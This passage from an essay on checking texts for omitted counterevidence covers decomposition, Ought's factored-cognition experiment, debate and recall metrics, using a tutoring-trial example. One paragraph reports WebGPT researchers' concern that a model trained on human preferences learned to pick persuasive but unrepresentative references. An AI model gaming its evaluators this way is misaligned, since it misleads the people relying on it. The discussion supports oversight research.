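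Some of this weakness may be fixable. When GPT-5.1 wrote such lists, its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98 once it could reason before answering. Writing a list is a different task from reviewing, but the result suggests that models can handle a short, closed domain if they work through it item by item. Better reasoning alone would not let the reviewer determine which of the two worlds is real.

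Popper accepted that scientists have to decide whether an apparent counter-instance is genuine, because a measurement may be wrong. Similarly, a critic who tries to refute the claim by producing one of the seven missing trials must also show that the trial counts against the conclusion and that it is major. The writer can reply that a single trial makes little difference, and in the tutoring example that is true of each of the seven.

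### Omissions that are major only together

Suppose a checker defines an omission as major if adding it would lower the probability a reader assigns to the text's conclusion by at least five percentage points. Seven judges each assess a different omitted trial. Each trial alone would lower the probability by only 4.4 points, so each judge correctly reports that the omission is minor, and the checker concludes that the text omits no major counterevidence. But adding all seven trials would lower the probability to about 0.4%.

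The effect of each trial depends on how many are already in the text. Adding them one at a time takes the probability from 98.5% to 94.1%, 80%, 50%, 20%, 5.9%, 1.5% and finally 0.4%. The fourth trial lowers it by 30 points and the seventh by about one, although the trials are equally good. Removing one of the seven from a text that reports all ten also looks minor, because it raises the probability only from 0.4% to 1.5%.

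American courts face the same problem when prosecutors withhold evidence. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Curtis Kyles, whom a jury had convicted of murder. The state had not disclosed statements by eyewitnesses and an informant, or a police list of cars at the scene that did not include his. The test was whether disclosure would have created a reasonable probability of a different result. The Court regarded the list as less important than the statements, but it held that the duty to disclose depends on "the cumulative effect of all such evidence". It suspected that the lower court had weighed the items separately. Four of the nine justices dissented, so the answer was not obvious even with the evidence weighed together.

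For independent trials, this is easily fixed by having the judges report factors, as in the earlier odds calculation, instead of changes in probability. The seven omissions together divide the odds by 4⁷, or 16,384, which is plainly major.

Scoring items separately stops working when the meaning of one depends on another. Suppose one document shows which firm marked the tests in all three successful trials, and another shows that the firm owns the tutoring programme. Neither document would worry a reader much on its own, but together they give a reason to doubt all three gains. If the firm would have reported gains whether or not the programme worked, the three trials provide no evidence either way, and the odds fall from 64:1 to 1:1.

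Statisticians see similar effects when they ask which data points would most change a result if removed. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes *amplification*, where a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects, and *cancellation*, where adding a point to a group reduces the group's effect. The paper proves that picking the points with the largest individual effects can miss the most influential group, even in ordinary linear regression with every individual effect measured exactly.

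The general repair is to make the global claim about sets of omissions. Let *T* be the evidence in the text, *h* its conclusion and *t* the threshold for "major". The claim then becomes:

$$\neg\exists S \subseteq D \setminus T:\; P(h \mid T) - P(h \mid T \cup S) \geq t$$

This version asserts that no set of omitted items would together lower the probability of the conclusion by *t* or more. It catches both the seven trials and the two documents about the firm, but checking it can take a very long time. Seven omitted items form 127 possible sets, but twenty form more than a million, and a judge who spent one minute on each set would need about two years without a break. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that a computer taking a millionth of a second per set would need roughly 200 days to test every set of 10 points from 100, and about four and a half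 years to test every set of 11.

A checker could instead build the set one item at a time, choosing the most damaging item and then reassessing the rest. Hu and colleagues found that reassessing after each choice improves the results, but the method can still fail. In an example from Konrad and Kuschnig, the most influential single point out of five is not in the most influential set of three, so a search that starts with that point misses that set. They also give a fast, exact method for cases where the effect of removing a set is one sum divided by another, but there is no obvious reason to expect written evidence to affect a reader's conclusion in that way.

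The option that takes the least work is to add all the omitted counterevidence at once and see how much the conclusion's probability changes. If every item lowers the probability regardless of which others are present, no smaller set can have a larger effect, so one comparison replaces the 127 needed to test every combination of the seven reports. But someone must first find all the items, and the judge needs to know how they are related. If the seven reports describe a single trial, the correct probability is 94.1% instead of 0.4%.

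### How do completeness, balance and emphasis differ?

The claim that no major counterevidence is omitted is a *completeness* claim, because it says everything of a certain kind in the domain appears in the text. It is either true or false, whereas factual recall is a proportion. The tutoring text, for example, has a recall of 3/10 for trials and 0/7 for unfavourable trials.

*Balance* compares a proportion with a target. If *u* of the *n* results in a text are unfavourable, the text is balanced when *u*/*n* is close enough to a target share *b*:

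$$\left|\frac{u}{n} - b\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the difference the checker tolerates. The share of unfavourable results in the whole domain, 7/10, is one possible target, though people may reasonably prefer others. Linguists also distinguish claims about proportions from claims about everything. *Generalized Quantifiers* lists "all", "no" and "some" separately from proportional expressions such as "most" and "at least half". One missing trial doesn't necessarily make a text unbalanced, just as one favourable trial cannot refute "most of the trials were unfavourable".

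*Emphasis* is fair if, for every item *x*, the share of the text that describes it, *w*(*x*), is close to the share it deserves, *d*(*x*). This is also a universal claim, but it requires two numbers for each item, and the second is a value judgment.

A text can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. In the table, balance means about seven-tenths of the evidence items are unfavourable, and emphasis means the ten trials get roughly equal space, with little for weaker evidence.

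| What the text contains | Completeness | Balance | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three gains only | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| All ten trials, with 1,200 words on the three gains and 50 on the other seven | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| All ten trials at equal length, and one line naming 20 teachers who praised the programme | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| All ten trials at equal length, but not the fact that hardly any pupils in the seven attended the sessions | Fail | Pass | Pass |

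The second text omits nothing, and seven of its ten results are unfavourable, but 96% of its words describe the gains. In the third, counting each teacher as one item makes the evidence look 23 to 7 in favour, although nobody would give a teacher's praise the same weight as a trial. The claim about omitted counterevidence remains true however much favourable material a writer adds. The fourth text presumably concludes that the programme doesn't work, and the attendance figures are major counterevidence to that conclusion. These figures don't come from a trial, so counting favourable and unfavourable trials wouldn't reveal that they are missing.

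If emphasis covers the whole domain, omission is the extreme case of giving an item too little weight. A text with exactly the right emphasis would include every item that deserved any space. But real checks have to allow some error, and small errors can add up, as they did with the tutoring trials. Suppose there are 100 equally good trials, half of which found gains, and a text describes only those 50, at equal length. Each trial deserves 1% of the words, but the trials in the text get 2% each and the others get none, so every trial is one percentage point from its fair share. A checker who allowed a difference of two points per trial would approve the text, even though it omits every trial that found no gains.

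## Does checking that claim bring back the judgment decomposition was meant to avoid?

Splitting a text into claims lets someone with little time or expertise check one claim against one passage. Adding the global claim "no major counterevidence is omitted" seems to remove that advantage. A judge who sees only this claim and the tutoring text doesn't know how many trials exist, so the verdict is a guess. A judge who has read all ten trial reports can answer correctly, but could also have seen that the text was one-sided just by reading it, so splitting it up achieved nothing.

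The objection is that the checker relies on an *unfactored judgment*, one made by a single person considering all the material at once. That person has to know what the text says, what it concludes, what the domain contains and how the omitted items combine, since seven omissions can each be minor but together reverse the conclusion. This is nearly the whole task, though it looks like another small check because it is stated in one short sentence at the end of a list.

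The global claim also limits how much anyone can trust the overall result. Suppose judges get each of the three claims about trials right 99% of the time, but the global claim right only 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four verdicts will be right about 58% of the time (0.99³ × 0.6). Perfect accuracy on the three trial claims would raise this only to 60%.

Real judges know things the checker hasn't shown them. A teacher may remember reading about an unsuccessful trial, and a language model's training data may have included a report of one. Such knowledge can expose a particular omission, but if the judge reports no omission, the checker can't tell whether the judge knew the field well or had never heard of it.

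### Could any fact turn out to matter?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general reason to doubt that isolated judges can settle what is relevant. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and language depend on specialised systems, or modules, but that thinking and forming beliefs probably do not. The most important feature of a module is that it is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning it can use only its input and the information it stores. In one optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, because the visual system can't use what you have learned.

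The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor thought two features of belief formation rule out encapsulation. Belief formation is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows could in principle bear on anything else they should believe. His example was that "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could see how to connect them. Belief formation is also *Quinean*, after W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends partly on properties of the whole belief system, such as simplicity. Fodor based both points on how scientists confirm hypotheses, and assumed that ordinary thinking is similar.

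Limiting a judge to a single node is deliberate, but the tutoring example shows how it can go wrong. Suppose a bus timetable shows that the last bus left before the tutoring sessions ended. That could explain why hardly any pupils attended in the seven unsuccessful trials, in which case those trials would provide little evidence about whether tutoring works. A judge who saw only the timetable would call it irrelevant, and one who saw only the attendance figures would have no reason to ask about buses.

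A checker can't avoid this by having a separate judge rule on the relevance of every known fact, because there are far too many facts and the ruling on each may depend on the others. Philosophers call a related difficulty the *frame problem*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved the technical version, which concerns artificial intelligence based on logic. The philosophical version asks how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly accurate as it acts, and Fodor discussed much the same question.

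Fodor was pessimistic about explaining how people judge relevance, not about whether they can, since they do it all the time. He wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought and belief, perhaps because these are not modular. For a checker, the question is whether several people can judge relevance when each sees only a small part of the evidence.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a weaker kind of encapsulation, in which a system can draw on some outside information but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as changing the meaning of "module" rather than refuting Fodor. Weaker encapsulation is still a sensible way to organise a check. A judge could start with one trial report and ask for more context when something looked odd. The judgments would no longer be isolated, but no judge would have to read everything.

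Deise (2008) argues that Fodor relies on a principle of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and that we should replace it with one that people could satisfy at least in principle. Applied to omissions, this suggests asking whether a reasonable search found any major counterevidence, instead of whether any exists anywhere. That question is more manageable, and a checker can split much of it into smaller questions.

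### How far can the claim be split?

Suppose a checker searches a trial register and two journal databases for evidence about the tutoring programme, and keeps a record of the search. The checker can then replace the global claim with four narrower ones:

1. The checker searched these three sources using these search terms.
2. Each result says what the checker's notes say it does.
3. Every result that is major counterevidence appears in the text.
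4. The search would have found any major counterevidence that exists.

Anyone can check the list of sources and search terms by reading the record and running the search again. Ten people can check the notes, each reading one trial report. To check whether the text includes the results, a judge needs only the text and one result at a time, so the seven unsuccessful trials need seven short comparisons. Some judgment about relevance remains, because an item like the bus timetable matters only in combination with another. But the search returns a finite list, and if two items seem connected, a judge can look at both.

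The last claim is the *adequacy claim*, that the search would have found anything major that exists. It concerns evidence the search did not return, so reading the results cannot confirm it. A judge needs to know, for example, how often researchers leave disappointing trials unpublished, or whether a search for "tutoring" would find a report that calls it "small-group catch-up teaching".

Let *M* be all the major counterevidence in the domain, *F* everything the search found and *T* everything in the text. The argument is then:

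$$M \subseteq F \quad\text{and}\quad M \cap F \subseteq T, \quad\text{so}\quad M \subseteq T$$

If the search found all the major counterevidence, and the text includes all the major counterevidence the search found, then the text includes all the major counterevidence. Local checks can establish the second condition. The first is the adequacy claim, which has the same form as the global claim but concerns what is missing from the search rather than from the text.

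The checker could try splitting the adequacy claim as well, for example into the claims that the register lists every trial of the programme and that the search terms match every relevant entry in it. The second is easy to check if the register is short, because someone can read all the entries. The first needs further support. The funder may have refused to pay for unregistered trials, but that helps only if this funder paid for all of them, which is another claim that nothing is missing. The checker could ask every school that used the programme, but would then need a complete list of schools.

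In practice, the checker can stop this apparent infinite regress. One option is to limit the domain to the register and accept a result that tells the reader less. Another is to find a reason why exceptions would be rare. For example, if the programme runs on licensed software and the publisher records every sale, an unknown trial would mean that a school had used the software without paying. That is possible but unlikely, and most people would be content to stop there.

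The checker can also measure how well the search works. If someone knows of 20 relevant trials from other sources and the search finds 18 of them, it probably finds about nine in ten trials like those. But known trials may be easier to find than unknown ones. Someone has to judge whether the known trials are typical, which again requires some idea of what is missing.

Ordinary claims also rest on assumptions that nobody checks. "This trial found a gain" might be false because the researchers made up the data, and a checker who tried to rule that out would soon face a regress too. FActScore avoids this by checking only whether a chosen source supports the claim. A checker can treat omissions the same way, by checking the claim "the text left out nothing major that the search found" against the search record. But readers usually trust a published trial report, and they have much less reason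 to assume that an arbitrary search was thorough.

Splitting the claim further is therefore worthwhile as long as each new claim is easier to justify than the one it replaces. That seems true of the sales records. It is less clear for a vague claim such as "the search terms were suitable", which restates the problem.

### How well do people notice what is missing?

Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews gives some evidence about how isolated judges handle this kind of task. Experts who had read a review made claims that they considered clearly true or clearly false, and built a tree of evidence for each. A second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from it. Judges who saw single steps of the argument then estimated how likely each step was to be valid.

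Ought made 51 trees, each in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone. At depth 1, they also saw supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2, some judges saw the claim with several subclaims, and others saw one subclaim with its quotations. Both kinds of step included rebuttals. Participants made 2,722 judgments. Ought based most of its analysis on the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judgments.

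| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The figures for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, and those for depth 2 cover 49. Evidence seems to have helped, but a judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. At depth 2, the procedure accepted only one false claim, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

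Ought also chose the rules for accepting a claim after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. The best rule at depth 2 relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step. Under three other rules, accuracy at depth 2 was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely, so small changes to the rule had large effects.

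Ought listed other limitations, which are good reasons not to rely heavily on the percentages. Its own employees wrote the claims and built the trees, knew what the experiment was for, and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some judges at depth 2 saw more text than those at depth 1, and the results don't show whether the extra depth made a difference.

In its analysis of individual mistakes, Ought accepted a claim if the 25th-percentile estimate for every step was above 50%. Nine false claims passed, eight of them partly because judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

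One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer had emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the political statement. The excitement was in fact about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could have spotted this gap by comparing the claim with its subclaims. Someone looking for an omitted trial has a harder job, because the trial is not in front of them and what they have read may not hint at it.

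The count of eight doesn't isolate the effect of missing evidence, because Ought could attribute each mistake to several causes. It also listed overly complex steps as a cause in eight cases, seven of which were among those it attributed to missing evidence. Simpler steps might have helped the judges notice the gaps. Ought suggested simpler steps and better training, but had not tried either.

An informed opponent helped less than one might expect. In the Chinese film example, the second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was no sentence to quote about something the reviewer had left out. Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations were accurate but misleading. They called the film's characters "kids" and "brats", which made the claim seem more likely than not. The rest of the review made clear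 that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered across a review of up to 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only 200. The claim passed even though the opponent had read the whole review.

Twelve true claims failed under the same rule, six of them because the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit in a small tree. For example, one reviewer conveyed approval of a film by describing its heroine's bad day at length. No single sentence had much about the film's quality, and a few short quotations could not reproduce the effect of the whole paragraph. A text's emphasis often also depends on a whole passage, so judges who see only extracts may miss it.

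These trials used one film review, which two people had read in full. A search for tutoring trials has neither advantage. But the judges were people with limited practice, and a language model that can reread a step many times might make fewer of these mistakes.

### Was the broad judgment there all along?

Defenders of decomposition can reply that adding the global claim does not create the problem. A full decomposition of a statement *s* needs a list of simpler statements and a further statement that they are enough:

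$$(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n) \rightarrow s$$

Somebody has to judge that last statement by looking at the parts together. In the tutoring text, the parts are the three successful trials and *s* is "the programme works". Factual precision doesn't include this judgment. A checker who adds the global claim makes explicit a judgment that the reader would otherwise have made without help.

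This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the check would be sounder without the global claim, but it doesn't show that the judgment is small. If the conclusion were only "at least three trials found gains", a judge could tell from the three claims alone that they are enough. Whether they are enough to show that "the programme works" depends on trials that aren't on the list. The step from parts to conclusion therefore already includes an adequacy claim, as does any argument from evidence to a conclusion that goes beyond that evidence.

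There may also be a good way to split a problem that nobody can find in advance. Suppose a checker reads the seven unsuccessful trials, notices the low attendance, asks why pupils stayed away, and only then thinks of the buses. Each question comes from the answer to the previous one, so a checker who had to write all the questions at the start would probably not have asked about bus timetables. Judges could pass notes to one another to get around this, but anyone who reads all the notes soon has the overview that splitting was supposed to make unnecessary.

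Critics of factored cognition, the idea behind Ought's experiment, think this difficulty is widespread. They give the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The result is often worse than a contract by someone who knows both the business and the law, because the owner doesn't realise which details are legally important and the lawyer doesn't know to ask about them. Production lines show that people can divide some work very well. But if even one essential part of a task can't be divided, success with the other parts isn't enough.

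The comparison with human organisations may be too pessimistic for AI systems. Employees have competing interests and take time to train, whereas many copies of one AI system could share the same goal and follow an elaborate procedure that someone had to design only once. Critics answer that well-meaning colleagues in small companies have trouble coordinating too. When checking for omissions, judges who coordinated better would find it easier to connect the timetable with the attendance figures once they had found both, but they still wouldn't know about an eleventh trial that none of them had come across.

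### Is a smaller judgment still worth having?

Even if some broad judgment always remains, it may be much smaller than the original one. Suppose an expert would need two days to read everything about the tutoring programme and judge the text as a whole. After the local checks, the expert might need only half an hour to decide from the search record whether the search was thorough. This is a real saving if the verdict on the search is about as reliable as the verdict on the whole text would have been.

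The remaining question also requires a different kind of knowledge. A librarian who knows nothing about tutoring may know which trials a register tends to miss. And because the adequacy claim is about a search method rather than one text, checkers can reuse the answer for many texts more easily than they could reuse a judgment of one whole text. If the librarian establishes that the register includes nearly all school trials since 2015, anyone checking a text about recent trials in schools can use that finding.

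Splitting the claim also makes disagreements easier to settle. Two people who disagree about whether the tutoring text is one-sided may just repeat their opinions. But if they agree about the results and disagree about whether searching two journal databases was enough, one of them can search a third.

The local checks may make the whole result look more certain than it is. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) raised a similar worry in *WebGPT* about a language model that searched the web and cited its sources. It made fewer false statements than the model it was based on, but its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations, so people might rely on them too much. A report that marks its sources, results and comparisons as checked could have the same effect if it also marks the adequacy claim as checked when nobody has examined it. Showing that claim separately,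 with the reasons for believing it, would be more honest.

### What does a search for omissions prove?

A checker can appoint an opponent to look for omissions instead of asking a judge whether anything is missing. The opponent needs to find only one serious omission to give the judge a specific item to consider. If the opponent produces an unsuccessful tutoring trial, the judge can read it and check whether it appears in the text. This helps because the claim that nothing serious is missing is easier to refute than to confirm.

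Nakano and colleagues had a practical reason to want such an opponent. They trained their model partly on the preferences of people who compared its answers using references the model had collected, because people find it much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true. But this also rewarded the model for picking references that people would find convincing, even when these did not fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this when the model accepted assumptions built into questions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

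*WebGPT* suggests *debate* as a possible remedy, in which developers would train models to find evidence both for and against a claim, but it does not test the idea. For the tutoring text, one model would look for trials that found gains and another for trials that did not, which would make a one-sided selection much harder to hide.

If the opponent finds nothing, however, the judge has learned only that this opponent found nothing. How much that is worth depends on the search. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the text omits something major, and let *s* be the chance that the opponent finds such an omission if there is one. If the opponent never raises a false alarm, the probability that a major omission remains after an unsuccessful search is:

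$$P(\text{omission} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Starting from a probability of 50%, the results are:

| Chance of finding an existing omission | Probability of an omission after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If an opponent finds no omission, the judge learns nothing when the search was lazy, but can conclude that an omission is unlikely when the search was very good. But the judge needs to know *s*, and claiming that *s* is high repeats the adequacy claim, this time about an opponent instead of a set of databases.

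The same difficulty appears in theoretical work on debate. One way to build a tree of arguments is to give each claim an extra node for the best objection to it. If the claim is sound, the correct answer at that node is that no objection succeeds, which a human judge can't verify directly. The judge can conclude this only if the opponent would have found any successful objection and had a reason to raise it, so the judge has to trust the opponent's ability.

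An opponent who gets credit for finding omissions may also raise trivial ones. Nearly every text leaves something out, and a determined opponent could present an omitted pilot study of eight pupils as decisive. The writer and the opponent can then answer each other, and if each reply sounds convincing, the result may depend on who speaks last. So the method needs judges who can tell a serious omission from a trivial one, as well as an opponent who can find serious ones. It helps if bad objections are easier to answer than good ones, but that isn't guaranteed, and Ought's judges struggled even with short arguments about films.

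Some omissions are impossible for any opponent to find. If researchers ran an eleventh trial and destroyed the records, no search would reveal it, and it would be unfair to fault the text for leaving it out. More often, the missing evidence is somewhere that nobody thought to look, so it helps to use opponents who look in different places. If the probability of an omission is 50%, and an opponent with a 50% chance of finding it finds nothing, the probability falls to 33%. A second opponent with the same chance, searching independently, would lower it to 20% by also finding nothing. If the second opponent searched the same database in the same way as the first, the probability would stay at 33%.

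## Can completeness be checked against a fixed set of sources?

A judge who relies on an opponent to find omissions has to trust the opponent's search. Another approach is to fix the sources in advance and measure the text's factual recall, which is the share of the sources' relevant facts that the text contains. As with the register of trials, the result applies only to those sources, so its value depends heavily on who chooses them and how.

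### Counting facts without a list

One early formula for recall doesn't use a list of facts at all. Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, give it as:

$$R_K(y) = \min\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\, 1\right)$$

*S*(*y*) is the number of facts in the text *y* that the evidence supports, and *K* is the number of supported facts the checker thinks a text should contain. If *K* is 10, the text that reports three successful tutoring trials has a recall of 3/10, or 30%.

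The formula takes little extra work, because a claim-by-claim check already produces *S*. It also avoids having to decide which facts a text should contain, and Dejl and colleagues agree that it is practically impossible to draw up a definite list. But the formula can't be used to identify what is missing, because the calculation doesn't include the missing facts. If the writer added seven true facts about the programme's price, founders and logo, recall would rise to 100% even though the text still left out the seven unsuccessful trials.

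*K* is also hard to choose. According to *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), Wei and colleagues used the median number of claims that a group of language models produced. A text's recall therefore falls if those models write more. If they all leave out the unsuccessful trials, *K* won't reveal the omission.

### Writing the list first

A *reference set* is the list of facts against which a checker computes recall. Researchers have evaluated search systems with such lists since 2003, when TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, introduced *nuggets*. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. An assessor reads the relevant documents and writes down short facts that a response clearly either contains or doesn't. The assessor marks a nugget as "vital" if a good response must contain it, then checks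 which nuggets each response contains.

This separates the broad task of deciding what belongs on the list from the smaller tasks of ticking off each item. Writing the nuggets by hand took about two and a half hours per topic, so Pradeep and colleagues had a language model write the nuggets and tick them off. They then compared the model's rankings of search systems with those from human assessors, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

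On topics where assessors had edited a machine-written list, the rankings of whole systems agreed well, at 0.887, but rankings of the answers to a single topic agreed much less, at 0.490 on average. The single-topic figure rose to 0.662 when the model used the assessors' list and only marked which items each answer covered, so a good part of the disagreement was about what should be on the list. Pradeep and colleagues consider the automatic version inadequate for diagnosing individual answers, which is what someone checking one text needs to do.

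Some later evaluations write nuggets as questions with accepted answers, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) automates writing them. In the automatic scoring that *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes, any one accepted answer earns full credit. This works when the answers are interchangeable. But if the question were "What did trials of the programme find?" and the accepted answers were "gains" and "no gains", the one-sided tutoring text would earn full credit.

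When nobody has prepared a reference set for a question, the set has to come from a search. Jafari and colleagues' system retrieves the top documents from a source such as Wikipedia or Google. A language model extracts short facts from each passage, and the system merges near-duplicates and ranks the remaining facts by importance. A judge then decides whether the text covers each fact on the final list. The simplest score is the share of those facts that the text covers.

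If each trial of the tutoring programme counts as one fact, the score depends on what the search finds:

| Trials the search finds | Recall of the text reporting three gains | Recall of a text reporting all ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3/10 (30%) | 10/10 (100%) |
| The three gains and three others | 3/6 (50%) | 6/6 (100%) |
| The three gains only | 3/3 (100%) | 3/3 (100%) |

In the last row, the slanted text and the full one have the same recall. A search could easily produce that row if journals had published only the successful trials. If the writer and the checker use the same search engine, the checker will tend to miss whatever the writer missed.

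It helps to compute recall separately for the unfavourable trials. The slanted text then scores 0/7, 0/3 and 0/0 in the three rows. The last score is undefined because the reference set contained no counterevidence, so the check tested nothing. The separate figure also shows which way the omissions lean. A text that reports three gains and two unsuccessful trials covers five of the ten, and so does one that reports one gain and four unsuccessful trials. But by the earlier odds calculation, the first leaves readers at 4 to 1 in favour of the programme and the second at 1 to 64.

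### Three ways to find the missing facts

Dejl and colleagues built checkers that report which facts are missing as well as how many. Each takes a question, a response and a set of background texts, which they assume contain all the key information. It sorts the relevant facts in the background texts into those the response covers, *A*<sub>in</sub>, and those it doesn't, *A*<sub>out</sub>. The score is:

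$$S = \frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}| + |A_{\text{out}}|}$$

They compared three ways of doing the sorting.

The *entailment* method splits the response and the background material into atomic claims and discards background claims with little relevance to the question. A language model then looks at two claims at a time, without the surrounding text, and judges whether one follows from the other. A background claim counts as covered if it follows from something in the response, directly or through a chain of other claims. With three claims in the response and 50 in the background, the model has to make 2,750 judgments.

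In the *question-answering* method, a model writes questions that the texts can answer, then answers each question once from the response and once from each background text. The method compares only answers to the same question, so it needs fewer comparisons, and the model can read a whole text while answering.

The *end-to-end* method puts the question, the background texts and the response into one prompt, and the model lists the covered and missing facts.

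To test these methods, Dejl and colleagues needed responses with known gaps. The first dataset, WikiContradict, contains pairs of Wikipedia passages that disagree, for example about whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. People had labelled 1,200 model responses by whether they used information from both passages, one or neither. The correct score was 1 for both, 0 for neither and something in between for one. A response that says only "yes, it works" is one-sided in the same way as the tutoring text.

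In the second dataset, ConflictBank, each of the 500 items has one text supporting a true answer and three invented texts supporting a false one. A response that gives only the true answer counts as incomplete, because completeness here means agreement with the background texts, whether or not they are accurate.

The entailment method did worst on both datasets with all five language models tested. On WikiContradict, the end-to-end prompt did better than question answering with four models, and the fifth showed no clear difference. On ConflictBank, question answering did better with three models and the end-to-end prompt with one. The best end-to-end version agreed with the labels 85% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the best question-answering version. Question answering varied less across models, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the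 end-to-end prompt.

Dejl and colleagues also checked the lists of covered and missing facts for 50 WikiContradict responses, without knowing which method had produced each list. The lists were fully correct in 24 cases (48%) for entailment, 33 (66%) for question answering and 44 (88%) for the end-to-end prompt. The test was strict, since one duplicate or misplaced fact made the whole output incorrect. The entailment method's most common mistake was putting facts in the wrong list, probably because the model judged claims without their context.

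### Does this favour judging the whole text at once?

The 88% doesn't show that splitting a text up is a mistake. The end-to-end judge was given both sides of the disagreement, and the task didn't require it to find a third passage that might exist somewhere else. It also split the task up within one prompt, by listing individual facts and sorting them instead of giving a single overall verdict.

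The result shows that comparing claims in isolation can be worse than reading them in context. The 88% and 48% figures are reasonably comparable because both methods used the same language model. The question-answering method used a different one, so its 66% partly reflects that model. All 50 responses also came from the dataset where the end-to-end prompt did best. On ConflictBank, which has longer texts, a review of a few outputs from one model found that the prompt sometimes failed to match facts that the response had worded differently.

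In *LongRecall*, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) found the reverse ranking. Their system matches a response against an existing set of reference facts. For each fact, software selects a few similar statements from the response, first by wording and then by meaning. A language model then judges whether any of these statements, alone or together, establish the fact. They compared this with a single prompt containing all the reference facts and all the statements, using the same model for both.

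The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its matches that were correct with the share of the true matches it found. The step-by-step system scored 0.86, 0.80 and 0.53 on three datasets, while the single prompt scored 0.52, 0.36 and 0.42. Another language model judged which matches were correct, and on a sample it agreed well with the researchers' own judgments. With the single prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to a statement in the response. Long lists may explain this, since questions in one of the datasets have 108 correct answers on average. A single prompt may work for two short passages but not for a hundred facts, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

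Having a list may matter more than the number of prompts. Fox and colleagues tested this with their altered medical notes by giving judges a complete note and a copy with one fact removed, each in a separate prompt with a transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of a judge that read the whole note and gave one verdict scored the incomplete copy lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with added or altered content, the figure was 79% to 94%. Rewording the instructions and asking several times did little to help the judges detect omissions.

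Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note did help. A version that used many prompts flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. A version that did all the steps in one prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both still missed most of the omissions. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of concrete facts, and the rest came from requiring a definite verdict on each fact.

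A list seems to help less when it doesn't come from a source document. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether answers to medical questions were complete. In one test, the models wrote their own checklist for each question, guided by two similar examples, and then marked 540 answers against it. Their scores distinguished complete from incomplete answers no better than guessing. A transcript shows what the doctor and patient discussed, but these models had to decide what a complete answer would contain.

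*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a model's support for a summary depends on a particular fact being in the source. If removing the fact makes no difference, the summary probably doesn't use it. On one small model, this test scored 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only read the texts and 0.5 for guessing. But it did much worse when the source used different wording, and someone still has to choose which facts to test.

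### Giving important facts more weight

A simple count weights all facts equally, as factual precision does. Jafari and colleagues therefore have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for *relevance*, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for *salience*, meaning how central it is to the topic. They convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them:

$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

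Here *r* is the relevance rating of fact *f*, *s* is its salience rating, and α and β set how much each rating counts. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the text covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

Suppose that α and β are both 1 and that the search finds all ten tutoring trials. A judge rates the three successful trials 5 for both relevance and salience, so each has an importance of 2. The judge rates the other seven 5 for relevance but only 2 for salience, because they are less well known, so each has an importance of 1.25. The slanted text's weighted recall is 6/14.75, or 41%. If the judge swaps the two groups' salience ratings, the recall falls to 3.75/17.75, or 21%. The system can also use the ratings to shorten the reference set. Under the first set of ratings, keeping only the three most important facts would give the slanted text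 a perfect score.

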